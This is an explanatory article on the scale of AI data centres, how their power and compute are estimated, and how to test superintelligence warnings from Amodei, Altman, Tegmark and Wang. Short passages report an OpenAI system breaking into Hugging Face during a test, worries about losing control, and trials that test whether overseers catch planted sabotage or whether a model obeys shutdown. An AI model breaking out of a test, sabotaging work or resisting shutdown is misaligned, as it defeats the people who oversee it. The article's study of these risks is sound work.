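# AI data centres of unprecedented scale: what the fears claim and how the claims can be assessed

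## What is an AI data centre, and what does it do?

An AI data centre is a building or group of neighbouring buildings full of computer chips specialised for artificial intelligence. Companies use these sites to train AI models, run them for customers and experiment on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of the largest sites, treats several buildings as one data centre if they are close together (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb) and share a facility operator or hardware owner. The buildings do not need a network link between them.

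Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were originally designed for video games and do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. NVIDIA is the best-known maker, and Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Ordinary data centres, the kind that hold websites and company email, have existed for decades. An AI data centre differs from them mainly in how much electricity it uses and how tightly it packs its machines.

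### From the substation to the chip, and the heat back out

Electricity reaches the site from the grid at 110 kilovolts or more. A substation there lowers this to between 11 and 35 kilovolts, according to *The Anatomy of AI Power*, a post on the forum LessWrong. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the next steps. Transformers reduce the supply to about 415 volts of alternating current, which then passes through an uninterruptible power supply. This equipment smooths out disturbances and provides power between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators, which are usually diesel. Metal bars called busways carry the power to the racks. Inside each rack, power supply units convert it to direct current at 54 volts, and further converters lower the voltage on the way to the chip. In a diagram from Texas Instruments' *Data centers evolve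 to meet AI's massive power needs* (2025), the last converter lowers it from 12 volts to less than one.

A rack is a cabinet a little over 2 metres tall. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a standard model, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates to the demand of 100 American homes. A rack in a data centre without AI commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. The GPUs are packed closely together because the fastest links between chips run over copper cable, which carries such signals only a short distance. Linking more chips this way therefore requires packing them more densely.

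Denser racks also strain the wiring because they draw more current. Power is voltage times current, so a 100-kilowatt rack at 54 volts draws about 1,850 amperes, and the one-megawatt racks that NVIDIA expects would draw ten times that at the same voltage. The industry has therefore begun to move to direct current at 800 volts, although most existing sites use alternating current up to the rack, according to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*.

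Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove heat this concentrated, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the hall. Operators commonly get rid of the heat outside in one of two ways. A water-cooled chiller, essentially a large refrigerator, can move it to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils instead and loses far less water. Both kinds of equipment are bulky and stand in the open, which is why satellite pictures help outsiders estimate a site's size.

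### IT power, total power and PUE

*IT power* is the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware: servers, network switches and storage. *Total facility power* adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Engineers measure this overhead with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), which is the energy a whole site consumes over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment consumes. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, while the Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts (MW) and above.

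To size a site, Epoch uses what it calls *peak PUE*, which is total capacity divided by IT capacity. This tends to be a little higher than average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. By default, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

In a breakdown based mostly on GB200 specifications, Epoch AI multiplied three overhead ratios: 1.53 for the rest of the server around the GPUs, 1.14 for other IT equipment, and a peak PUE of 1.4. The product is 2.44, so only about 41 per cent of the electricity entering such a site at full load reaches the GPUs.

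The phrase "a 100 MW data centre" is ambiguous because it can refer to IT power or to the site's total power. If the IT equipment needs 100 MW, the whole site needs 120 to 140 MW, so comparing one company's IT power with another's total power can introduce an error of up to 40 per cent. Both figures are also capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

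### What a model is, and why it needs so many chips

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a file of numbers called *weights* (or parameters). The largest models have a trillion or more. A comparatively short program converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word).

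The weights come from *training* rather than being written by hand. They start out random. The training program has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Post-training* follows, now largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. When this is done, the developer has a finished file containing the weights.

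*Inference* means running that file. The program uses the fixed weights to produce a token from the input text, appends the token to the text, and repeats. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use.

Training needs many chips because it involves so much arithmetic. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years even if the model fitted in its memory. More chips shorten training only if fast links connect them, because each chip works on a share of the data or of the weights, and the chips have to pool their results before the next step can begin. The same number of chips scattered across unconnected offices would have the same total speed on paper but would be almost useless for training. NVIDIA describes thousands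 of GPUs computing and exchanging data in near-perfect unison, with a rack's power draw swinging between about 30 and 100 per cent of its maximum in milliseconds.

In inference, memory is usually the reason the work has to be spread over several chips. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100, the NVIDIA chip commonly used as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes thirteen of them, and the conversations in progress need further memory. A GB200 rack pools about 13,400 gigabytes, enough for a dozen copies of those weights. SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, points out that this pooled memory lets an operator spread a large model over dozens of chips within one rack and avoid the slower network between racks.

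### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that can have a fractional part. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP and a machine's speed in *FLOP/s* (FLOP per second), much as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and would have taken the same number on a slower computer. Chip makers confusingly write "FLOPS" for the speed. A person doing one operation a second on a pocket calculator, without sleep, would need about 63 million years to match one second of an H100 at full speed.

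A chip's "full speed" depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 binary digits (bits). Halving the bits makes the numbers less precise but roughly doubles the speed. SemiAnalysis lists a GB200 GPU at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, 5,000 in 8-bit and 10,000 in 4-bit. Data sheets often give figures twice as high because they assume *sparsity*, a technique that speeds up networks in which many weights are zero and the zeros fall in a regular pattern.

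Epoch's *H100-equivalent* fixes the format so that sites with different chips become comparable. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 3,958 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit format with sparsity. As far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, so it halves that figure:

H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

By this measure, one GB200 GPU equals about 2.5 H100s. Dividing the GB200's 4-bit speed with sparsity by the H100's 16-bit speed without sparsity would give a ratio of 20, even though both speeds are correct. The H100 data sheet is more confusing still, because 1,979 also appears there as the 16-bit speed *with* sparsity.

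H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, leaving out memory and the speed of the links, though both matter a good deal in practice. NVIDIA's newer GB300 chip has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, but more memory, faster 4-bit arithmetic and a higher power rating. Because a given power supply can run fewer GB300s, a site full of them can score lower in H100-equivalents than one full of GB200s. An operator who mostly serves very large models might still prefer the GB300 site.

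### From 100 MW to FLOP/s

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and spends all of it on GB200 NVL72 racks.

1. **Power per chip.** NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* budgets 1.2 MW for a block of eight racks, which hold 576 GPUs. That is about 2,083 watts per GPU, including its share of the other IT equipment.
2. **Number of chips.** 100,000,000 watts ÷ 2,083 watts ≈ 48,000 GPUs, in about 667 racks.
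3. **Speed.** 48,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (8-bit, no sparsity) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
4. **H100-equivalents.** 2.4 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 121,000.

The result is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses. Epoch estimated that the site had 254,674 H100-equivalents when it had 206 MW of IT power, or about 124,000 per 100 MW. This is a weak check, because Epoch relies on much the same formulas.

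The most important assumption is the type of chip. For the H100, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's power (up to 700 watts) by 1.82 to cover the rest of the system. For the new Rubin generation, NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100 MW site but does not specify whether the 100 MW includes cooling.

| Chip | Power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | Peak 8-bit FLOP/s, no sparsity | H100-equivalents |
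|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,274 W | 78,500 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 78,500 |
| GB200 | 2,083 W | 48,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 121,000 |
| Rubin | 2,500 W | 40,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | 354,000 |

With the same electricity, Rubin chips provide between four and five times as much computing speed as H100s, so a figure in megawatts alone leaves computing speed uncertain by that factor. The headline figure for speed also depends on the number format. NVIDIA's ratings for the same 40,000 Rubin chips range from 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in the most precise of the listed formats to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 4-bit with sparsity, a factor of 25.

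At its theoretical peak of 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the GB200 site would take 24 days to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. Real workloads never reach that peak, and at a third of it the job would take about ten weeks.

### Building, chips, model, copies

That calculation covers only electrical supply and hardware, not which model the hardware trains or runs. People who talk about "a data centre" often switch between four different things: the building, the chips in it, the models a developer trains on those chips, and the copies of models that run on them.

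The owner of an AI data centre's chips, the operator of the facility and the user can be different companies in different places, so Epoch's records list them separately. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Location is also a poor guide to who uses a data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States, but cautions that customers elsewhere can rent many of these machines over the internet.

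A model is even less tied to a particular building. A developer can train it at one site and send its weights, which are stored as a file, to twenty others. The trillion-weight example above would fit on an ordinary consumer hard drive. A copy is one running instance of the model, and the number of copies at a site can change from hour to hour with demand. An operator who doubles the chips in a building can run twice as many copies, or give each copy more computing time per question, but the weights don't change until someone trains a new model.

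## What do the warnings about intelligence in data centres claim?

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In October 2024 he published a long and mostly hopeful essay on what AI might do for medicine, poverty and government, and in it he used what has become the best-known phrase in this debate, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, meant it as a summary of six properties of what he calls powerful AI:

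- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, to the point of proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and works through them alone, asking questions where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
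- The resources that trained it can run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Only the number of instances depends directly on the size of the site. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, but he also wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He thought the system wouldn't transform everything overnight because cells grow at their own pace, particle physicists lack data however clever they are, and laws and habits change slowly.

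Amodei returned to the phrase in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to describe dangers. He repeats the definition, then asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. The adviser would have to worry about the newcomers' own aims, their use by terrorists or a dictator, mass unemployment, and the speed of change. Amodei doesn't derive the 50 million, which he offers as a number for the thought experiment ("say, 50 million"). His figures for speed vary. The definition has 10 to 100 times human speed, while the thought experiment has "hundreds of times faster" and, in the same sentence, ten actions for every human one. A footnote to the 2024 essay bases the original range on models of the time, which read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote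 one in perhaps 20. The speed at which a model reads and writes may differ a good deal from the speed at which it solves a hard problem.

Amodei wrote the second essay to jar people and start a public debate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic, which he leads, sells access to Claude, and he wants governments to regulate the industry. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that managing AI was "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

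### Altman, Tegmark and Wang

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast early versions of "true superintelligence" within perhaps a couple of years at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). If that is right, he said, "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside inside of data centers" than outside by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and added that "of course we could be wrong". Forbes India reported the statement as a comparison with human minds, which is probably what he meant, although "outside" also includes laptops and phones. OpenAI had customers in India. Altman said in the same speech that more than 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week and that India was the fastest-growing market for Codex, the company's programming tool.

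Max Tegmark, an MIT professor with no AI model to sell, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is petitioning to halt the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Tegmark suggested imagining a "massive cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all of humanity", which he said would certainly count as superintelligence. He gave this as an example of what the term covers and attached no date to it. He separately forecast that if companies race without restraint to build billions of superintelligent robots, the probability that people lose control in the next few decades is "way above 50%".

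The most recent statement came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who posted on X on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". He was reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, made with Claude's help. Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so the models will be able to automate AI research and improve themselves. He also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). In the passages that reporters quoted, he doesn't forecast a factor of 1,000, explain the number or mention data centres.

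His employer, Meta, plans capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, driven largely by AI infrastructure, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. In January, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised investors a big year for "personal superintelligence".

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The idea that Wang calls "recursive self-improvement" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", as quoted by CBS News. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

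Good compared his machine with one person at a time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways in which a system could outdo people:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, in Bostrom's example, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
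- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. No single member has to be cleverer than a person.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee with a thousand years to spare would still not work out algebra.

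Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two, but in the short run claims about each need different evidence. The country Amodei describes has all three features: fast instances, millions of copies, and minds better than those of Nobel laureates. Altman and Tegmark compare totals, so their remarks best fit a collective superintelligence. Wang's thousandfold system sounds like a quality superintelligence, although his words would also fit a system that did ordinary work a thousand times faster.

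### Five claims and how to test them

Taken together, the statements contain five claims. A reader can consistently accept some of them and reject the others.

1. AI data centres have reached an unprecedented size.
2. Larger sites yield more capable models.
3. One site can run a whole workforce of copies.
4. The result exceeds people in the quality of its thought, and not only in speed or number.
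5. People could not understand it or control it.

The claim about size is the easiest to check. More finished buildings, live substations and installed chips than any earlier site had would support it. Announced sites that are still bare ground, or halls waiting for a grid connection, would count against it. Of the four speakers, only Amodei ties his claim to size, saying that millions of instances match the clusters projected for about 2027.

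The claim that larger data centres will produce more capable AI rests on what Amodei calls scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better at every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. In a later essay, Amodei writes that the country of geniuses is likely if these laws hold for "only a year or two longer". Lockwood quotes Amodei's earlier prediction, from January 2025, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require "millions of chips". The clearest evidence would come from training two models by the same method with different amounts of computation, then testing both on problems written afterwards. The claim would be doubtful if ten times the computation produced almost no improvement, or if a rival kept matching the model trained with more computation while using a fraction as much. Comparing one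 year's product with the next provides weaker evidence, because developers change their data and methods at the same time. A larger site also doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model, since it may run more copies of an old one.

Few people dispute that the chips that trained a model can run a great many copies of it. It is less clear whether the copies amount to a *workforce*. The claim would be stronger if they finished long jobs that employers now pay people to do, with little supervision, and if total output rose roughly in step with their number, and weaker if extra copies added little. Amodei himself gives a reason they might add little: an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a million of them may repeat a mistake that a million different people would catch. They can at least cooperate to some degree.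 CBS News describes today's agents (models that act on their own through software) as already able to work together, and points to the OpenAI system that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

Evidence for quality of thought would be a result that the best specialists had sought for years without finding, and that other specialists then confirmed. A correct proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be close to the best possible example if the decisive ideas came from Claude. Giella reports that Alpöge guided the model through the proof before it "began to leave me in awe", so both the mathematics and the division of credit need checking. A fatal error in the proof would remove this example without refuting the claim. It would be stronger evidence against the claim if models continued to excel where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but stayed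 mediocre where it can't.

Wang's argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to everything else. It assumes that intellectual tasks have a single order of difficulty, so that a system able to solve the Riemann hypothesis must already be able to do AI research. But people find multiplying twenty-digit numbers harder than recognising a face, and for decades the reverse was true of computers. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that researchers disagree on whether intelligence is one thing or a collection of separate abilities. Wang also concedes that gaps remain, and *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him listing them as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Those are large gaps, and Amodei expects the physical world to limit how fast even a genius can experiment.

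ASI-Bench is one attempt at a direct test. Turing Post describes it as sixty research projects across eleven sciences. Each project comes with four levels of help, starting with the full procedure. A system that still succeeds without help is doing more of the thinking itself, so the benchmark tests independence as well as skill. To support a claim as strong as Wang's, though, a system would have to outperform good human researchers on the same projects.

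The last claim, about understanding and control, combines several complaints. Wang called Claude an "alien mind that we don't understand", referring to the model's inner workings. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he also warned of progress "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor", which concerns how fast results arrive. Altman told the Security Council that AI "moves so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening" or step in, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*.

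Understanding a system is also neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked, and engineers who understand a chain reaction can still lose control of one. Trials could test both understanding and control. Testers might plant sabotage in a model's work and see whether trained overseers find it, or check whether a system obeys an order to shut down. The claim would gain support if overseers missed more and more sabotage as models improved, and lose support if they kept up, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Such a trial wouldn't require a large data centre, and a model small enough to run on a single rack could fail it.

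### Phrases without a unit

Some of these phrases describe quantities that anyone could count, while others only sound as if they did.

| Phrase | Speaker | What one could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of instances | Amodei | Copies running at the same moment |
| 10 to 100 times human speed | Amodei | Words read or written per minute |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | Amodei | Experts' ranking of the work, field by field |
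| More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Altman | No agreed unit |
| Smarter than all of humanity together | Tegmark | No agreed unit; success on problems that have defeated everyone would be a sign |
| 1,000 times smarter | Wang | No agreed unit |

"A thousand times" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as distance or computing speed. IQ has no true zero. A score records a person's place in a population, because test makers fix the average at 100 and spread the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall within 15 points of it. Someone who scores 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, and a score of 100,000, a thousand times the average, would mean nothing.

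Chess comes closer to giving "1,000 times better" a meaning. On the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in a single game (counting draws as half a win). Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, so "1,000 times better at chess" could mean a lead of 1,200 points. But most fields have no such matches, and the number would measure how reliably the system beats a person rather than how much better its work is, since a very small advantage that never failed would produce enormous odds.

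Altman's claim about "intellectual capacity" is also hard to test because it requires adding up people and machines. That means deciding how many copies of a model equal one person, and at what work. Data centres might come out ahead years earlier if the measure were words written per day than if it were research problems solved. His next sentences in Delhi are much easier to test. He said a superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", or do better research than the best scientists. The claim about intellectual capacity resembles a vague one he made in June 2025, when he wrote that ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, "in some big sense" (The Washington Times, 2025).

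Without an agreed threshold for superintelligence, people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it has arrived. On the day Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Elon Musk announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*.

### The doubters, and the charge of marketing

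Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in mid-2025 that there was "no way in hell" superintelligence would arrive within two years. According to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg goes all-in on AI and might even beat Sam Altman*, he also doubted the approach of scaling up language models to get there. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that larger language models will still make things up and reason unreliably. Both objections dispute the step from more computation to better thought, but not the claims about the size of the sites or the number of copies. LeCun's two years end in mid-2027, so it is too early to judge his prediction. Post-training by reinforcement learning has complicated the argument over method, because a model that improved through practice on tasks wouldn't prove that scaling alone was enough.

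Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that current systems are "nowhere near" matching the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects comprehensive human-level skill to take years, if not decades, and gives multitasking as an example of something people still do better. Mitchell's "nowhere near", like Wang's thousand, has no unit, but West's example can be tested. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming", and that the danger lies in the people who own the technology.

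Others suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch. A company that plans to spend $140 billion in a year needs investors to believe that something enormous is coming, and an alarming forecast can persuade them as well as a cheerful one. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as a "positioning statement". According to Xataka's *El jefe de IA de Meta duda de que podamos controlar*, some readers of Wang's post took it as the story that the head of Meta's superintelligence laboratory has to sell, and others asked sarcastically whether Meta would use the technology to show people better advertisements. Another suspicion is that an established company frightens the public so that governments will hold its rivals back. Ojha sets out that charge against Amodei in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* but rejects it, seeing him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

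The usual reply is that these people are warning against their own products, which would be an odd way to sell them. This has some force, but "our product may be too powerful to control" is a boast about power as well as a warning, and a company can say it without giving anything up. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity. Wang could point to one, since Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He also cited Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to self-improving AI, but serving customers is also how Meta would earn its money back. The statistician Will Fithian agreed with the thrust of Wang's post but noted in Common Dreams that it didn't suggest that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. In an August essay that Giella quotes, Zuckerberg himself wrote that he couldn't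 understand why anyone who expected AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it.

A stronger answer to the marketing charge is that people with nothing to sell say similar things. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the race between companies threatens every nation, and in the same speech urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Both men may be wrong, but a wish to raise a share price doesn't explain their warnings. A commercial motive is only a reason to check a claim more carefully, and doesn't make the claim false.

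### What opposition to data centres measures

In an August 2026 survey by the news outlet Heatmap, 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centre development in their communities. The New Republic cites this result in its article on the Security Council warnings but gives no breakdown by reason, so the figure can't be read as a measure of opposition to superintelligence. Some people may object because of electricity bills, water, noise or the loss of farmland, and may never have heard of a "country of geniuses". The figure may also leave out people who fear superintelligence but don't mind a data centre nearby, because they know that a model trained anywhere can run anywhere.

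A pollster could fairly cheaply separate opposition to AI from opposition to a data centre's local effects. The pollster would ask one group about a large AI site and another about a site that stores ordinary business data but has the same power demand, water use and noise. The difference in opposition would show how much the AI itself matters to people, though some of that would still be worry about jobs. The pollster could also ask opponents of the AI site whether they would still object if it had its own power supply and used no local water.

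Politicians have their own reasons to link the two. After Wang's post, Senator Bernie Sanders called in a single sentence for a national moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The moratorium would appeal to someone worried only about a water bill, but every existing site could keep training models under it.

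## How can an outsider check how large a data centre is?

Companies often announce how large their data centres will be, but few publish how much equipment is running in one today. Outsiders can find evidence in local permits and in satellite images, which show the site and its cooling equipment. Epoch AI combines this evidence to estimate a site's power and computing capacity. It publishes its formulas and some of its mistakes, so other people can check its work.

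### Finding a site and recognising it from the air

The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement, a commercial database or a post on social media, and these often name only a town or county. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers learned that some were in Madison County. They searched the county on Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and recognised the buildings' design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

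From above, the main hall of a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a very large, flat, pale roof. Epoch looks for a combination of three things around it:

- **Cooling equipment.** These are rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** They appear as rows of plain boxes along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually a grey slab with boxes and cables in the open. In China it is often inside a building of its own, with only the cables showing.

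The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit research group, explains in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that a similar building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Most of the relevant features are recognisable in a satellite picture where each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, but seeing the small fans on a chiller requires 30 centimetres or better. The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides free and frequent pictures with ten-metre pixels, which are good enough to date the clearing of land or the completion of a roof, but not to count fans. A recent high-resolution picture costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

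### Permits and company statements

Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit even if it only runs them in emergencies. The permit documents, which many local governments put online, give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Multiplying the two gives the total backup capacity, which operators often size to cover the whole site at peak load. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes, and increasingly at the largest AI sites, much lower than peak power, so relying on generators alone can greatly underestimate a site's size. Gas turbines need an air permit too. The application files may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner.

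Permits are among the best sources on what a company intends to build, but plans change. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. A permit may also be unavailable to the public, because publication rules vary between local governments and even more between countries.

Company statements sometimes include details that photographs can't show, such as the number of chips. Crusoe, the company behind the Abilene site, gave both its power capacity and its number of GPUs in a 2024 report. Announcements can also overstate progress. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with pictures of the site. Eighteen days before the announcement, builders had not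 finished laying the foundations, and the steel neared completion only around August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the company's schedule clearly slipped. In October 2024 it expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and six months later it gave December 2026 for the initial phase alone.

### From fans to megawatts

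A site can't keep more equipment running than its cooling system can serve. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features visible in a picture: its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then lead to the power of the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

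Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. It is therefore more than 1 but less than the peak PUE (by default 1.2 or 1.4).

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, makes a good worked example because a permit happens to state its cooling capacity.

1. **Count the equipment.** The picture shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across.
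2. **Apply the model.** It gives 210.5 MW of cooling in total, or about 30 MW per tower.
3. **Compare the permit.** The document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. So 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW, less than 1 per cent above the estimate.
4. **Work out the power.** Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead somewhere between 1 and 1.2 gives an IT power of 175 to 210 MW. Multiplying that by 1.2, the default for Google, gives 210 to 253 MW for the whole building.

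The permit confirms only the cooling capacity. Google may have installed more cooling than its computers need, and neither the picture nor the permit would show that.

### Counting chips instead

If the number and type of chips are public, there is a shorter route:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the rest of its server, and the factor of 1.14 accounts for the overhead of other IT equipment. Epoch trusts this method more than the cooling model but seldom has the numbers to use it.

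The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI until his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file with the American securities regulator before they sell shares to the public, lists the first group of chips at the site as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch takes this to mean server power, which is about 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying the 210 MW by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power.

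Even a published chip count can be ambiguous. NVIDIA's "GB200 superchip" contains two GPUs, so a count of 110,000 GB200s could mean either 110,000 or 220,000 GPUs. The filing's figure must refer to single GPUs, because 220,000 would leave each with less than one kilowatt of server power, about half the amount in NVIDIA's own design.

Most sites have no published chip count, so Epoch AI estimates one. It estimates the IT power from the cooling, infers the chip type from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs. For instance, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses NVIDIA B200s. An estimate in H100-equivalents can therefore be wrong because of an error in either the chip type or the power.

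### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For an estimate of 500 MW, the true figure should then be between about 360 and 700 MW. In the other 20 per cent of cases, manufacturers' specifications allow an error of up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

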